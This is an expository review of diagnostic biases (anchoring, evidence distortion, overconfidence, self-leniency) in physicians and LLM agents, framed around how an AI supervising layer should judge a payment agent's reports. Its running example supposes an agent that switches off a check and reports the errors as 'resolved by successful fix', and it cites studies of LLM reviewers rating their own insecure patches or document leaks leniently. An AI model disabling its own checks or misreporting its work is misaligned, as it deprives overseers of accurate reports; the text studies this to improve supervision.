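A randomized trial avoids most of these problems. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021) had 156 medical students and 44 physicians assess a simulated patient, a mannequin voiced by an experienced physician. The patient was having a heart attack and said his family physician had sent him in. In the control version, the family physician had called it only an emergency. In another version, the family physician had diagnosed a pulmonary embolism.

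In the control version, 92% of students recognised the heart attack, but only 27% did after hearing the family physician's wrong diagnosis. For physicians, the figures were 95% and 65%. A family physician's opinion is evidence, so some shift towards it is reasonable. But nearly everyone in the control groups reached the right diagnosis within four minutes, so the patient's answers and the examination should have been enough to outweigh that opinion.

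Meyer and colleagues gave the participants who heard the wrong diagnosis an extra minute to question it, but they asked roughly as many questions as the control groups. The students asked a median of just one question specific to a pulmonary embolism. Of the physicians who heard the wrong diagnosis, 91% either recognised the heart attack or ordered a full ECG, which would most likely have prevented harm, compared with only 54% of the students. The trial of physicians stopped early because the difference in diagnoses was already large, and stopping early tends to exaggerate an effect.

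Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question*, found no drop in accuracy when a referral letter suggested a wrong diagnosis. They gave medical interns six written referral letters, some with a correct diagnosis, some with a wrong one and some with none. In the main analysis of 39 interns, average accuracy was 0.51 with a wrong suggestion and 0.46 with none. The interns did list fewer possible diagnoses when the letter suggested one, whether or not the suggestion was right.

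Staal and colleagues may have got a different result because their interns had all the findings in front of them, while the participants in Meyer's trial had to ask for theirs. But *The impact of the framing effect on performance* (2025) doesn't fit this explanation. In that randomized trial, medical officers handled a simulated anaesthetic emergency after a handover with a misleading or a neutral emphasis, and the emphasis made no difference to how quickly they diagnosed it.

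A diagnosis can also gain authority each time someone passes it on, even if nobody adds evidence. One physician writes "possible pulmonary embolism", the next leaves out "possible", a third copies the result, and a fourth finds three records that agree. The vasculitis diagnosis gained authority in a similar way. Suppose an explanation starts at a probability of 0.25, and one physician's opinion should triple its odds, which raises the probability to 0.50. A reader who mistakes three copies of that opinion for three independent opinions will triple the odds three times and arrive at 0.90.

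A supervising layer can inherit a diagnosis too. Suppose an error count falls to zero overnight. The lower-level agent might send an alert reading "errors resolved by successful fix", or it might report when the count reached zero and that it has no record of anyone deploying a fix. Ly and colleagues suggest giving physicians signs and symptoms instead of a diagnosis, and the second alert follows that advice. If the agent does send an explanation, it should attach its source and evidence, so that the supervising layer doesn't mistake repeated copies of one explanation for independent confirmation. The supervising layer also has reason to be cautious because the agent, unlike a family physician, may have caused the anomaly it is explaining.

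Judgments of this kind do influence LLMs. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models gave lower ratings when their prompt included an earlier score, though other wording in the prompt also changed, so the score may not account for the whole drop. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) is even closer to the payment case. When the prompt stated how many errors there were, GPT-5.4 and two Claude models reported counts close to that number. Two Gemini models were much less affected but still reported too few errors, so a model that is less prone to anchoring can still be inaccurate.

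### Finding faults in cloud software

Root cause analysis, the task of finding the component that caused a failure, resembles supervision more closely than diagnosing patients does. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on this task, ranging from Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) to Command R+ (104 billion). Their 48,000 simulated runs covered 300 faults in two systems, each made of many small services that depend on one another.

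For each fault, the model received the alerts that the fault had triggered and had to give three ranked explanations, each naming a faulty component and a type of fault. In some runs the model also received a full map of the system and answered in one go. In others it explored the map with tools. Qwen 3 32B did best, but even in its best setup, its three explanations included the right component and fault type for only 36% of faults in the smaller system and 9% in the larger one. Random guessing would have achieved 6% and 0.4%.

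The tools helped some models trace how a fault had spread but rarely helped them identify the fault, and the smallest models often did worse with the tools. The models tended to fixate on alerts about calls between services and overlook other connections, such as which services shared a machine, so they often did better when those alerts were removed.

Riddell and colleagues also sorted the ways the reasoning went wrong into 16 types:

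| Group | Reasoning failures |
|---|---|
| General | Inventing evidence; putting causes after their effects; claiming unsupported causes; relying on weak evidence; anchoring; using invalid logic; contradicting oneself |
| Specific to root cause analysis | Misreading a metric; blaming the component that reported a problem; blaming one copy of a service without specific evidence; choosing evidence arbitrarily |
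| Procedural | Failing to update a belief; treating imagined tool results as real; speculating excessively; repeating oneself without progress; making arithmetic mistakes |

GPT-5 then labelled these failures in 3,073 of the runs. The four associated with the largest drops in accuracy were anchoring, failing to update, choosing evidence arbitrarily and repeating oneself. When GPT-5 flagged any one of these, the model was at least 45% less likely to answer correctly than in runs without that flag, a drop of at least 15 percentage points. This held for identifying the component, the fault type and both together.

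The label "anchoring" is a little misleading. GPT-5's instructions were to apply it when a model considered fewer than two reasonable alternatives, which is closer to premature closure. The label "failing to update" is closer to anchoring as defined here. It applied when a model kept a claim that later evidence contradicted, as many models did with their first diagnoses in OncoRounds. Neither label measures whether a model gave its first explanation too much weight.

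These results are associations, so they don't show that anchoring caused the wrong answers. A difficult fault or a weak model could explain both sticking to one idea and getting the answer wrong. GPT-5 also had the true cause of each fault when it applied the labels. Its instructions warned against flagging a failure just because an answer was wrong, but having the true cause could still have made a model's persistence look worse. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 labelled runs and report very high agreement (a kappa of 0.92), which suggests the labels are consistent but doesn't rule out this bias.

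Some of the other associations show why caution is needed. Models that blamed the component reporting a problem were more likely to have a correct answer somewhere in their list, but this doesn't imply that the mistake helps. Riddell and colleagues attribute the association to the requirement for three explanations, since a model could give a correct explanation first and then make the mistake while padding out the list.

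### Anchoring in stronger search agents

Researchers disagree about whether stronger models anchor less. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two studies that found less anchoring in reasoning models and another in which stronger GPT models kept anchoring even when told to ignore the anchor.

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten models that used a search tool to answer questions about invented people and events, such as who directed a fictional symposium. The first page of results always had one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one that was irrelevant, and only their order changed. Putting the wrong document first made nine of the models more likely to give the wrong answer, by between 8 and 66 percentage points. The increase was 26 points for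 Claude Opus 5 and 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, had too many missing responses to tell whether order affected its answers. When Xiao and Yu instead put all the relevant documents in the prompt, they detected an effect of order in only one model, Qwen3-Next.

This fits the idea that anchoring matters most when the diagnostician has to gather the evidence, but the comparison isn't quite fair. In Xiao and Yu's example, the full set had three documents supporting the right answer and two supporting the wrong one. An agent that searched once and opened both relevant results had used all three of its tool calls and seen one document on each side. With the evidence evenly split, the best response may have been to decline to choose, as GLM-5 did in 89% of runs and Opus 5 in only 3%. The experiment shows that many models let the order of results decide between equally supported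 answers, which is a weaker finding than showing that they ignore good evidence.

When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 runs where it opened the right document and in 43% of the runs where it didn't open it. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always opened the right document but still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those runs.

Xiao and Yu also tested something close to an inherited diagnosis. They added a hint in which the user named a wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check. Accuracy fell by 42 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 44 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, but did not detectably fall for Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Sonnet 4.6. Sol never followed the hint in the 66 runs where it opened a document contradicting the hint, but it found such documents far less often than it did without a hint. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 opened them about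 as often as they did without a hint, yet their accuracy still fell by 15 and 21 points.

The keyword search tool may have been part of the problem for the GPT models. Luna often included the suggested name in its searches, so it got back more documents supporting that name. A supervising layer could search its logs the same way. If an alert attributes an anomaly to a successful fix and the layer searches for "fix", it will mostly find records about fixes and may miss the edited configuration.

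## Fitting the evidence to the favoured explanation

Confirmation bias here means looking mainly for evidence that supports the explanation already favoured, as when a supervising layer searches its logs only for "fix". In evidence distortion, the layer finds the edited configuration but interprets it as supporting that explanation more than it does. In explaining away, the layer recognises that the edit doesn't fit the explanation, then finds a reason not to count it, such as an unreliable timestamp.

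An auditor could spot a biased search in a list of queries, but distortion of the findings can occur even after a thorough search. Medical writers often call both problems confirmation bias. For example, AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, summarises a 2012 experiment on distortion as evidence of confirmation bias, although the physicians received every finding from the experimenters and could not search for more.

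### Eight responses to an anomaly

In *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (1993), Chinn and Brewer used the history of science and classroom studies to classify how people respond to data that contradict their theory. They listed seven responses, which differ in whether the person believes the data, offers an explanation and changes the theory. When they tested the list in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (1998), they added an eighth, professing uncertainty about whether the data are valid.

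In the payment-checking case, suppose the favoured theory is a successful fix and the anomaly is the edited configuration:

| Response | Believes the data? | Explains them? | Changes the theory? | What the supervising layer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | No | No | No | Closes the case without mentioning the edit |
| Rejecting | No | Yes | No | Decides that the record of the edit is a glitch |
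| Professing uncertainty | Undecided | No | No | Reports that it can't tell whether the record is genuine |
| Excluding | Either | No | No | Leaves the edit to the team that manages configurations |
| Holding in abeyance | Yes | Not yet | No | Lists the edit as unexplained and assumes it will turn out to fit the fix |
| Reinterpreting | Yes | Yes | No | Treats the edit as the fix |
| Changing a minor part of the theory | Yes | Yes | Slightly | Keeps the fix, but adds that the edit is hiding a few leftover errors |
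| Changing the theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Concludes that the agent switched off a check |

Other researchers divide the responses differently. Potvin's synthesis, as described by Research Outreach, lists 11 types, including not noticing the contradiction.

Rejection is common even when the data are sound. Chinn and Brewer cite a study of chemistry undergraduates whose correct laboratory results contradicted what they believed. Of these students, 45% said the results were wrong, and about half of those could give only a vague reason or none. Reinterpretation can be more extreme. One student read about data that Chinn and Brewer had designed to contradict the theory that a meteor caused a mass extinction. The student wrote that the data "further proves" the theory and rated the theory more believable than before.

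Chinn and Brewer were writing for science teachers, who already know which theory their students should end up with. A supervising layer has no such answer in advance, so it can't treat the first seven responses as mistakes. Astronomers in the late 1800s knew that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's mechanics and held the problem in abeyance. Newton's theory turned out to need replacing, but abandoning it then, with nothing better available, would have been a poor decision.

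### How to measure distortion

To measure distortion, a researcher needs to know how someone without a favoured explanation would read the same evidence. In *Information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments* (2012), Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues gave 102 family physicians three cases, each with two competing diagnoses. One patient had fatigue that could come from depression or diabetes. Each case began with information that strongly favoured one diagnosis, then presented neutral findings one at a time. After each finding, the physicians rated which diagnosis it favoured and then updated their overall judgment.

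A control group of 36 physicians rated the same findings in random order, with each finding attached to a different patient, so they could not develop a favourite diagnosis. A finding's distortion is the difference between a physician's rating and the control group's average, and it is positive if the physician's rating favours the diagnosis that was leading at the time. Suppose the control group thinks that wanting to do little in the evenings except watch TV supports depression and diabetes equally. If a physician who already suspects depression rates this finding two points towards depression, the distortion is 2.

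The distortion was real but small, averaging 1.04 points on a 21-point scale among physicians with more than ten years in practice and 1.78 among the rest. The last case ended with findings that contradicted its opening information. Of the physicians who had initially favoured the diagnosis suggested by that opening information, 56% kept it. Physicians who distorted the evidence more were more likely to keep their first diagnosis, but the link could be very weak, because the odds ratio of 1.4 has a confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.79.

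Some of the difference from the control group may also be legitimate. A patient's remark about evenings can mean something different after a description of low mood than after a description of constant thirst, and the control group saw the remark without either description.

### Marking down the rival

A physician can distort a finding by overstating its support for the leading diagnosis or by understating its support for the rival. Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer (2014), in *Predecisional information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*, measured the two separately by asking physicians to rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly each finding supported each diagnosis. Compared with a control group, 96 physicians rated support for the rival 0.89 points too low on average and support for the leader 0.20 points too high, though the second figure was not statistically distinguishable from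 zero. A second experiment compared 85 physicians with their own ratings from a separate session a month apart and found similar results, with support rated 0.82 points too low for the rival and 0.09 points too high for the leader.

If supervising layers behave similarly, they may judge fairly how well the edited configuration fits the explanation that the fix succeeded, but their judgement of how well it fits the explanation that a check was switched off would be less trustworthy.

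These physicians were less stubborn than those in the 2012 experiment. After the contradictory findings, 33% favoured the diagnosis the case had opened with, 54% favoured its rival and the rest were undecided. Everyone had seen the same findings in the last case, and the diagnosis that came first was chosen at random, so if order made no difference, the opening diagnosis and its rival should have had about equal support. The later evidence seems to have influenced the physicians more than the earlier evidence, which is the opposite of anchoring.

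The rating scales used in these experiments may have contributed to this. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016), in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, had 50 physicians think aloud while using either one scale for both diagnoses or a separate scale for each. The type of scale affected how often physicians spoke against the rival diagnosis, but had no detectable effect on how often they spoke in favour of the leading one.

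Unlike these four experiments, *The Role of Predecisional Information Distortion in Misdiagnosis* (Nurek, Kostopoulou and Vadillo, 2016) let its 148 family physicians choose which findings they saw. Each saw a case with a common, harmless explanation and a rare, serious one that the findings could not rule out, so the patient needed a referral. Physicians who started with the harmless diagnosis tended to end with it, and distortion statistically accounted for all of that link. Of those who ended with the harmless diagnosis, 70% did not refer the patient, compared with 3% of those who ended with the serious one.

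The two groups looked at similar numbers of findings, which suggests that the wrong diagnoses came from interpreting the evidence rather than gathering it. But the groups could have chosen different findings, so this doesn't rule out confirmation bias. The analysis also can't show that distortion caused the wrong diagnoses, because the physicians rated each finding and updated their diagnosis at nearly the same time.

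### Striking clues that mislead

Sometimes one vivid finding is enough to make a physician favour an explanation. Suppose a patient with an overactive thyroid complains of weak muscles and also takes a statin, a cholesterol drug known to cause muscle problems. The statin draws the physician's attention, though it has nothing to do with the illness. In *Exploring the role of salient distracting clinical features*, Mamede, Splinter and colleagues (2012) looked for errors caused by such distractions in the answers of 34 residents (physicians in specialist training) and 50 medical students, who had diagnosed some cases quickly and others after working through the evidence methodically.

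When the residents worked quickly, 21% of their diagnoses were wrong in a way that matched a distracting clue, compared with 12% when they worked methodically. Correct diagnoses rose from 43% to 52%, and other kinds of error hardly changed. The students did no better when they worked methodically. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the students didn't know enough to tell which findings mattered.

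Five specialists graded the participants' answers and then decided which clues were distracting. Once they had seen a common wrong answer, they may have found it easy to pick out a clue that could have prompted it. That could inflate both percentages, but it doesn't explain the gap between them, because the specialists didn't know which answers were quick.

In *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?*, Mamede, Van Gog and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of distracting clues directly by adding them to cases or leaving them out. In complex cases, 72 residents gave the correct diagnosis 43% of the time without a distracting clue, 36% with one near the end and 18% with one at the beginning. The drop from 43% to 36% was not statistically significant. The order of information mattered much more here than in the experiment with cardiology residents, perhaps because a striking clue is a stronger anchor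 than an ambiguous ECG.

The early clue may have distorted how residents read what followed, but it could also have made them stop early. The same doubt applies to the medical students who read faster after an early clue. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have kept reading mainly to verify their first idea.

### Evidence that an AI agent saw and lost

An AI agent diagnosing a software fault can find the decisive evidence and still give the wrong answer. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 failed attempts by a single LLM agent to find the faulty component in a system of many small services. In 57, the agent stopped at a symptom, such as an error code, before it reached the cause. In the other 43, it had seen evidence of the true cause but left that cause out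 of its final answer (8 attempts) or ranked it below other candidates (35 attempts).

In one failure, an online shop's front end was handling a request and waited 48.2 seconds for the recommendation service, but the service recorded only 2 milliseconds of work. The delay therefore had to be in the network between them, which was losing data sent to one copy of the service. The agent had both numbers, yet it ranked the true cause seventh and blamed the product catalogue, which was working normally. The catalogue appeared eight times in the trace and so produced three times as many tool results.

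This resembles distortion only loosely, because nothing in the example indicates that the agent favoured the catalogue early and then misread the evidence to suit it. Zhang and colleagues think the important numbers became hard to pick out as material accumulated in the agent's context (the text the model reads at each step). That is plausible, but their other experiment gives it little support. When they forced the agent to continue for more rounds, its accuracy kept rising, even though every round lengthened the context. The benefit of searching further may have outweighed the harm from the longer context.

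This is indirect evidence about supervising layers, and the agent was deliberately basic. But a supervising layer also reads traces, and a noisy component can fill a trace just as the catalogue did.

### Plausible causes for real outages

For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 reports of real incidents at five cloud services, including Microsoft Azure and GitHub. They removed sentences that gave away the cause and asked LLMs to work it out from the title and a short summary. They checked 375 answers by hand, from three models on 25 incidents per service: GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Of these answers, 99 (26%) were correct, and only 7 of those matched the real cause precisely.

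| Type of wrong answer | Number |
|---|---|
| Invented or false facts | 84 |
| Faulty reasoning | 73 |
| Declined to name a cause | 16 |
| Other | 103 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that invention and faulty reasoning dominate, but their largest category is "other", defined as unknown error, so the share of invented causes is uncertain. It is clearer that the models rarely declined to answer, even when the cause could not be determined from the summary.

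In July 2022, for example, customers of two Google services could not attach files to support requests because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers. Given a summary of the incident, a model attributed the failure to the upload function, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database". The summary contained no evidence of a load balancer problem. An engineer with only that summary would also have had to guess, so the best answer would have been that the cause was unknown.

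But the model's answer scored well on the automatic measures that researchers often use for this task. Some of these measures count the words an answer shares with the correct one. Explanations of outages often have the form "A happened because of B", and A is already in the summary. A model can repeat A, get B wrong and still share many words with the correct answer.

The payment case shows how badly this can go. Suppose the correct explanation is "Errors fell to zero because the agent switched off a check". One common measure takes the longest run of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, doubles its length and divides by the total number of words in both:

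| Answer | Shared words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Errors fell to zero because the agent fixed a bug" (wrong) | 8 | 16/21 = 0.76 |
| "The agent disabled part of its own checking" (right) | 2 | 4/19 = 0.21 |

Measures that compare meaning should do better, but BERTScore, the one Tran and colleagues used, barely separated the models. The three hand-checked models averaged between 79 and 82 out of 100 on each service, although about three-quarters of their checked answers were wrong. GPT-5.2 scored lower than the older GPT-4.1 on all five services, but nobody checked its answers by hand, so we can't tell whether it was less accurate or just worded its answers differently. Tran and colleagues warn about this weakness, but they give only one example and don't report how often wrong answers outscore right ones.

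### Is a fluent explanation more likely to be correct?

Fluency is evidence that an explanation is correct only if correct explanations are fluent more often than wrong ones. In CloudIR-Bench, 26% of answers were correct. With that as the base rate, if 95% of correct explanations and 90% of wrong ones were fluent, Bayes' rule would give a fluent explanation a 27% chance of being correct, barely higher than the base rate. If only 45% of wrong ones were fluent, the chance would be 43%. These fluency percentages are invented, but LLMs write well whether or not they are right, so the first case is probably closer to the truth.

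Sound reasoning is better evidence of a correct diagnosis than good prose is. In OncoRounds, models with higher-rated reasoning tended to make better diagnoses. Detail is less helpful than it looks, because models can invent evidence that makes an explanation more convincing but no more likely to be true. Of the three models that Tran and colleagues checked, GPT-4.1 gave the most correct answers (34) but also the most answers with invented facts (36). Riddell and colleagues also found models inventing evidence.

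Specific details make an explanation easier to test, but they are useful only once somebody checks them. "A fix solved the problem" is hard to test. If the explanation is that an engineer deployed a fix at 02:10, the deployment should have left a record, and the explanation fails if there isn't one.

### When the sensor really is faulty

Dismissing an anomaly can also be the right thing to do. Suppose a supervising layer is 90% sure that the payment agent is working normally when a monitor reports that the agent has paid an invoice twice. The monitor gives the wrong reading 20% of the time, whether or not anything is amiss. The probability that the agent is working normally is now:

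(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

A false alarm is still the best guess. The layer would seem to an observer to be dismissing the only evidence against its favoured explanation, but it would be right to do so if the monitor is faulty. The remaining 31% chance that the alarm is not false may still justify a check, depending on what a double payment would cost.

If a second, independent source with the same error rate also reports a double payment, the probability that all is well falls to 0.36, and the layer should change its conclusion. People don't always revise their conclusions when they should. Chinn and Brewer describe experiments by Gorman, who told participants that results contradicting their hypothesis had a 20% chance of being wrong. Participants often rejected such results, and groups found it harder to abandon a rule even after they had clearly disproved it.

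More alarms from the same monitor may add no evidence, just as copies of one physician's opinion add none, but checking the bank's own records could settle the question.

The physicist Richard Muller, whom Chinn and Brewer quote, estimates that scientists who dismiss every claim of a great discovery will be right 95% of the time. They will also miss every great discovery. A supervising layer that dismissed every alarm could be right just as often, but it would be useless because it would miss every real problem.

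Dismissing evidence is reasonable when the reason for dismissing it can be tested. For example, a monitor that falsely reports double payments should also make mistakes on test payments whose details are already known. Chinn and Brewer describe a class who believed that a light bulb uses up electric current. When two meters showed the same current on either side of the bulb, some students said the equipment was broken and proposed changing the bulb and the battery. They were wrong about the current, but replacing the parts was a sensible way to test their claim about the equipment.

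The layer also has to apply the same doubts to readings that support its favoured explanation. In another study that Chinn and Brewer describe, a ninth-grade girl believed that mustard causes colds and that chocolate bars don't. The evidence she saw followed the same pattern for both foods, with colds occurring whether or not people ate them, but she concluded that chocolate made no difference and that mustard was probably to blame. A supervising layer makes a similar mistake if it dismisses a monitor's alarm as unreliable, then takes the absence of an alarm from the same monitor the next night as proof that nothing is wrong.

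## Overconfidence and lenient review of one's own work

Calibration is the match between how confident a judge is and how often the judge is right. If a well-calibrated physician is 80% sure of each of 50 diagnoses, about 40 should be correct. If only 25 are, the physician is overconfident. A single wrong diagnosis doesn't show overconfidence, because someone who is 80% sure expects to be wrong sometimes.

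Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, supplies data for a worked example. Six models answered questions about an invented set of financial documents, in which the relevant files sat among many irrelevant ones, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Claude Fable 5 did as follows:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap (points) |
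|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–59 | 6 | 1 | 16.7% | 42.5% | +25.8 |
| 60–79 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 72.0% | −28.0 |
| 80–89 | 26 | 17 | 65.4% | 85.4% | +20.0 |
| 90–100 | 81 | 72 | 88.9% | 93.5% | +4.6 |
| All | 118 | 95 | 80.5% | 88.2% | +7.7 |

The last row shows that the model was overconfident by 7.7 points on average. That figure lets underconfidence in one group cancel overconfidence in another, so researchers often use the expected calibration error, which ignores the direction of each gap and weights it by the number of answers:

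(6 × 25.8 + 5 × 28.0 + 26 × 20.0 + 81 × 4.6) / 118 ≈ 10 points

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same calculation gives about 19 points. It rated its confidence at 90 or more on 118 of 123 answers, and 81% of those were correct. Both errors may be overestimates, because the automatic grader sometimes rejected correct answers over their wording. The two smallest groups in the table are also too small to support firm conclusions.

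Calibration doesn't measure discrimination, the ability to tell good answers from bad ones. A model that was 80% sure of every answer and right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone choose which answers to check. Researchers measure discrimination with a score called AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy can also improve when calibration does not, as has happened with structured reflection.

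### Physicians and hard cases

In 2013, Meyer, Singh and colleagues (not the Meyer who ran the heart attack trial) gave 118 US general internists two easier and two harder written cases. The information for each case came in four stages, from the patient's history to definitive tests. After each stage, the physicians listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

The physicians diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If those scores mean 72% and 64%, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones.

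Before seeing the definitive tests, the physicians could ask for more tests, second opinions, referrals or reference materials. The more confident they were, the fewer tests they requested. *Bold and Wrong*, an article about the experiment, reports that they mostly didn't seek more tests or consultations for the harder cases, though they did ask for more reference materials. It also quotes Singh calling their certainty on these cases "really high". However, a rating of 6.4 is only moderate, and the bigger problem is how little their confidence fell on the harder cases.

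Some of this overconfidence may come from the choice of cases. A case can be hard because it looks like a more common disease, and a physician who can't tell that the patient is an exception has little reason to be less confident than usual. So four cases chosen for being difficult can't show how overconfident physicians are in ordinary practice. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* (Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues, 2016) gave the experiment a low quality score, as it did for 12 of the 20 studies it reviewed. But it used a scale designed for observational studies, which is poorly suited to an experiment with written cases.

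An overconfident supervising layer will also gather too little evidence. In the payment case, a layer that assigns a 99% probability to nothing being wrong will skip the $100 check. If it is right only 80% of the time at that confidence level, the check is actually worth $1,600.

### Agents predicting their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate agent running on the same model then read each patch (a proposed change to the code) and estimated the chance that it worked. The reviewing agent could explore the code but not run the tests. In a second version, it was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

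| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that worked | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate, standard review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC, standard review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The standard reviewers were far too optimistic and could barely tell working patches from broken ones. Looking for bugs sometimes helped a lot. In one task, a plausible one-line fix failed. The standard reviewer had given it an 85% chance of working, while the bug-hunting reviewer had given it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the new field.

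On average, though, GPT-5.2-Codex only became more pessimistic, lowering its estimates by 11 points for working patches and 12 for broken ones. Rescaling its original estimates to match its track record would have cut the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-hunting. But rescaling can't improve discrimination, so the estimates would still have been a poor guide to which patches to check. The other two models did lower their estimates more for broken patches, but with so few tasks this could be chance.

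Kaddour and colleagues also asked the agents for confidence estimates while they were working. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and the drop was similar in successful and failed runs. A supervising layer that stopped runs when confidence dropped would therefore have stopped many that were going to succeed.

### What stated confidence measures

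A model's stated confidence may reflect how likely it is to stand by an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. Kumaran (2026) tested this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* by having models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". In the four models tested without extended reasoning, confidence usually predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Four reasoning models showed a similar pattern.

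That could happen even if confidence were an honest estimate of correctness, because a model might withhold any answer below some level of confidence. Kumaran therefore compared stated confidence with the probabilities the models had assigned to the answer options, which predicted correctness better. After Kumaran removed the overlap between the two measures, what remained of stated confidence still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but barely predicted whether the answer was right. When an agent reports that it is 95% sure, a supervisor may learn mostly that the agent intends to go ahead.

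The usefulness of a model's confidence varies by task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on the narrow and unusual task of identifying a young author's answer. For five of them, confidence either carried no information about correctness or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found agents' confidence useful for ranking their actions, but too high to read as a probability without rescaling.

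Models' internal activity may indicate their accuracy better than their stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in that activity, almost unrelated to the signal behind stated confidence. Developers can train models to report confidence more accurately, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports improvements from one such method across 16 benchmarks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that prompting, by contrast, doesn't consistently remove overconfidence.

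### Leniency towards one's own work

An overconfident reviewer is too sure of its judgments, whoever did the work. A lenient reviewer rates its own work more favourably than it would rate the same work from someone else. A reviewer can have either fault without the other. For example, one that gives every patch a 90% chance of working when half of them fail is overconfident but not lenient.

Comparing a model's ratings of its own work with its ratings of another model's work can't by itself show leniency, because one model's work may be better. In a smaller test by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both rated GPT's patches about 20 percentage points more likely to work than Gemini's. GPT gave its own patches an average chance of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. In the main experiment, GPT's patches did work more often.

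Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, avoided this problem by keeping the work the same and changing where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, the model saw the action in a new context, as part of the user's message. In the "previous turn" version, the action appeared as the model's own earlier output, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" version, the model produced the action and rated it in one response.

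They count ten models but name eleven: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4o, which is missing from their ranking of ten. The main tests covered four kinds of action:

- Code patches that might or might not fix a reported problem.
- Insecure patches that models wrote after following misleading comments planted in the code.
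- Prepared examples of computer use, such as responses to scam emails.
- Simulated office work in which an assistant could leak confidential documents.

Every model rated its own actions more favourably in at least some settings. On code correctness, AUROC fell from 0.99 when the reviewer saw its own patch in a new context to 0.92 when the patch was in a previous turn and 0.89 when it was in the same turn. The reviewer therefore ranked a broken patch above a working one in about 1% of pairs in a new context and 11% in the same turn. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for broken patches. In one setting, leniency made a reviewer five times as likely to approve an insecure patch.

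In the simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context but rated the same leak at 0 when it appeared to be its own action. The opposite reversal also occurred, but was five to ten times rarer.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating insecure code and found no consistent effect on its leniency.

The 0.99 baseline is surprisingly high, since Kaddour's reviewers also had a separate context and scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Kaddour's tasks were harder, which may explain much of the difference. A new context can remove leniency, but it doesn't give a reviewer the ability to detect harder bugs. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple conversations, so the size of the effect in long agent runs is unknown.

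### Telling the model whose work it is

Simply telling the reviewer who wrote a patch had little effect. Khullar and colleagues presented insecure patches in a new context and said they were written by the reviewer, said they were written by another model, or named no author. Average ratings typically differed by less than 0.5 points out of 10 across these conditions.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated sets of story ingredients from 1 to 7. All ten gave higher scores to sets labelled "your own selection" than to sets labelled as another language model's. The average difference was about 0.4 points, regardless of who had actually chosen the ingredients. The apparent contradiction between the two experiments is mostly about whether to call an effect of this size important, since 0.4 on a seven-point scale is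 about as large as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 10.

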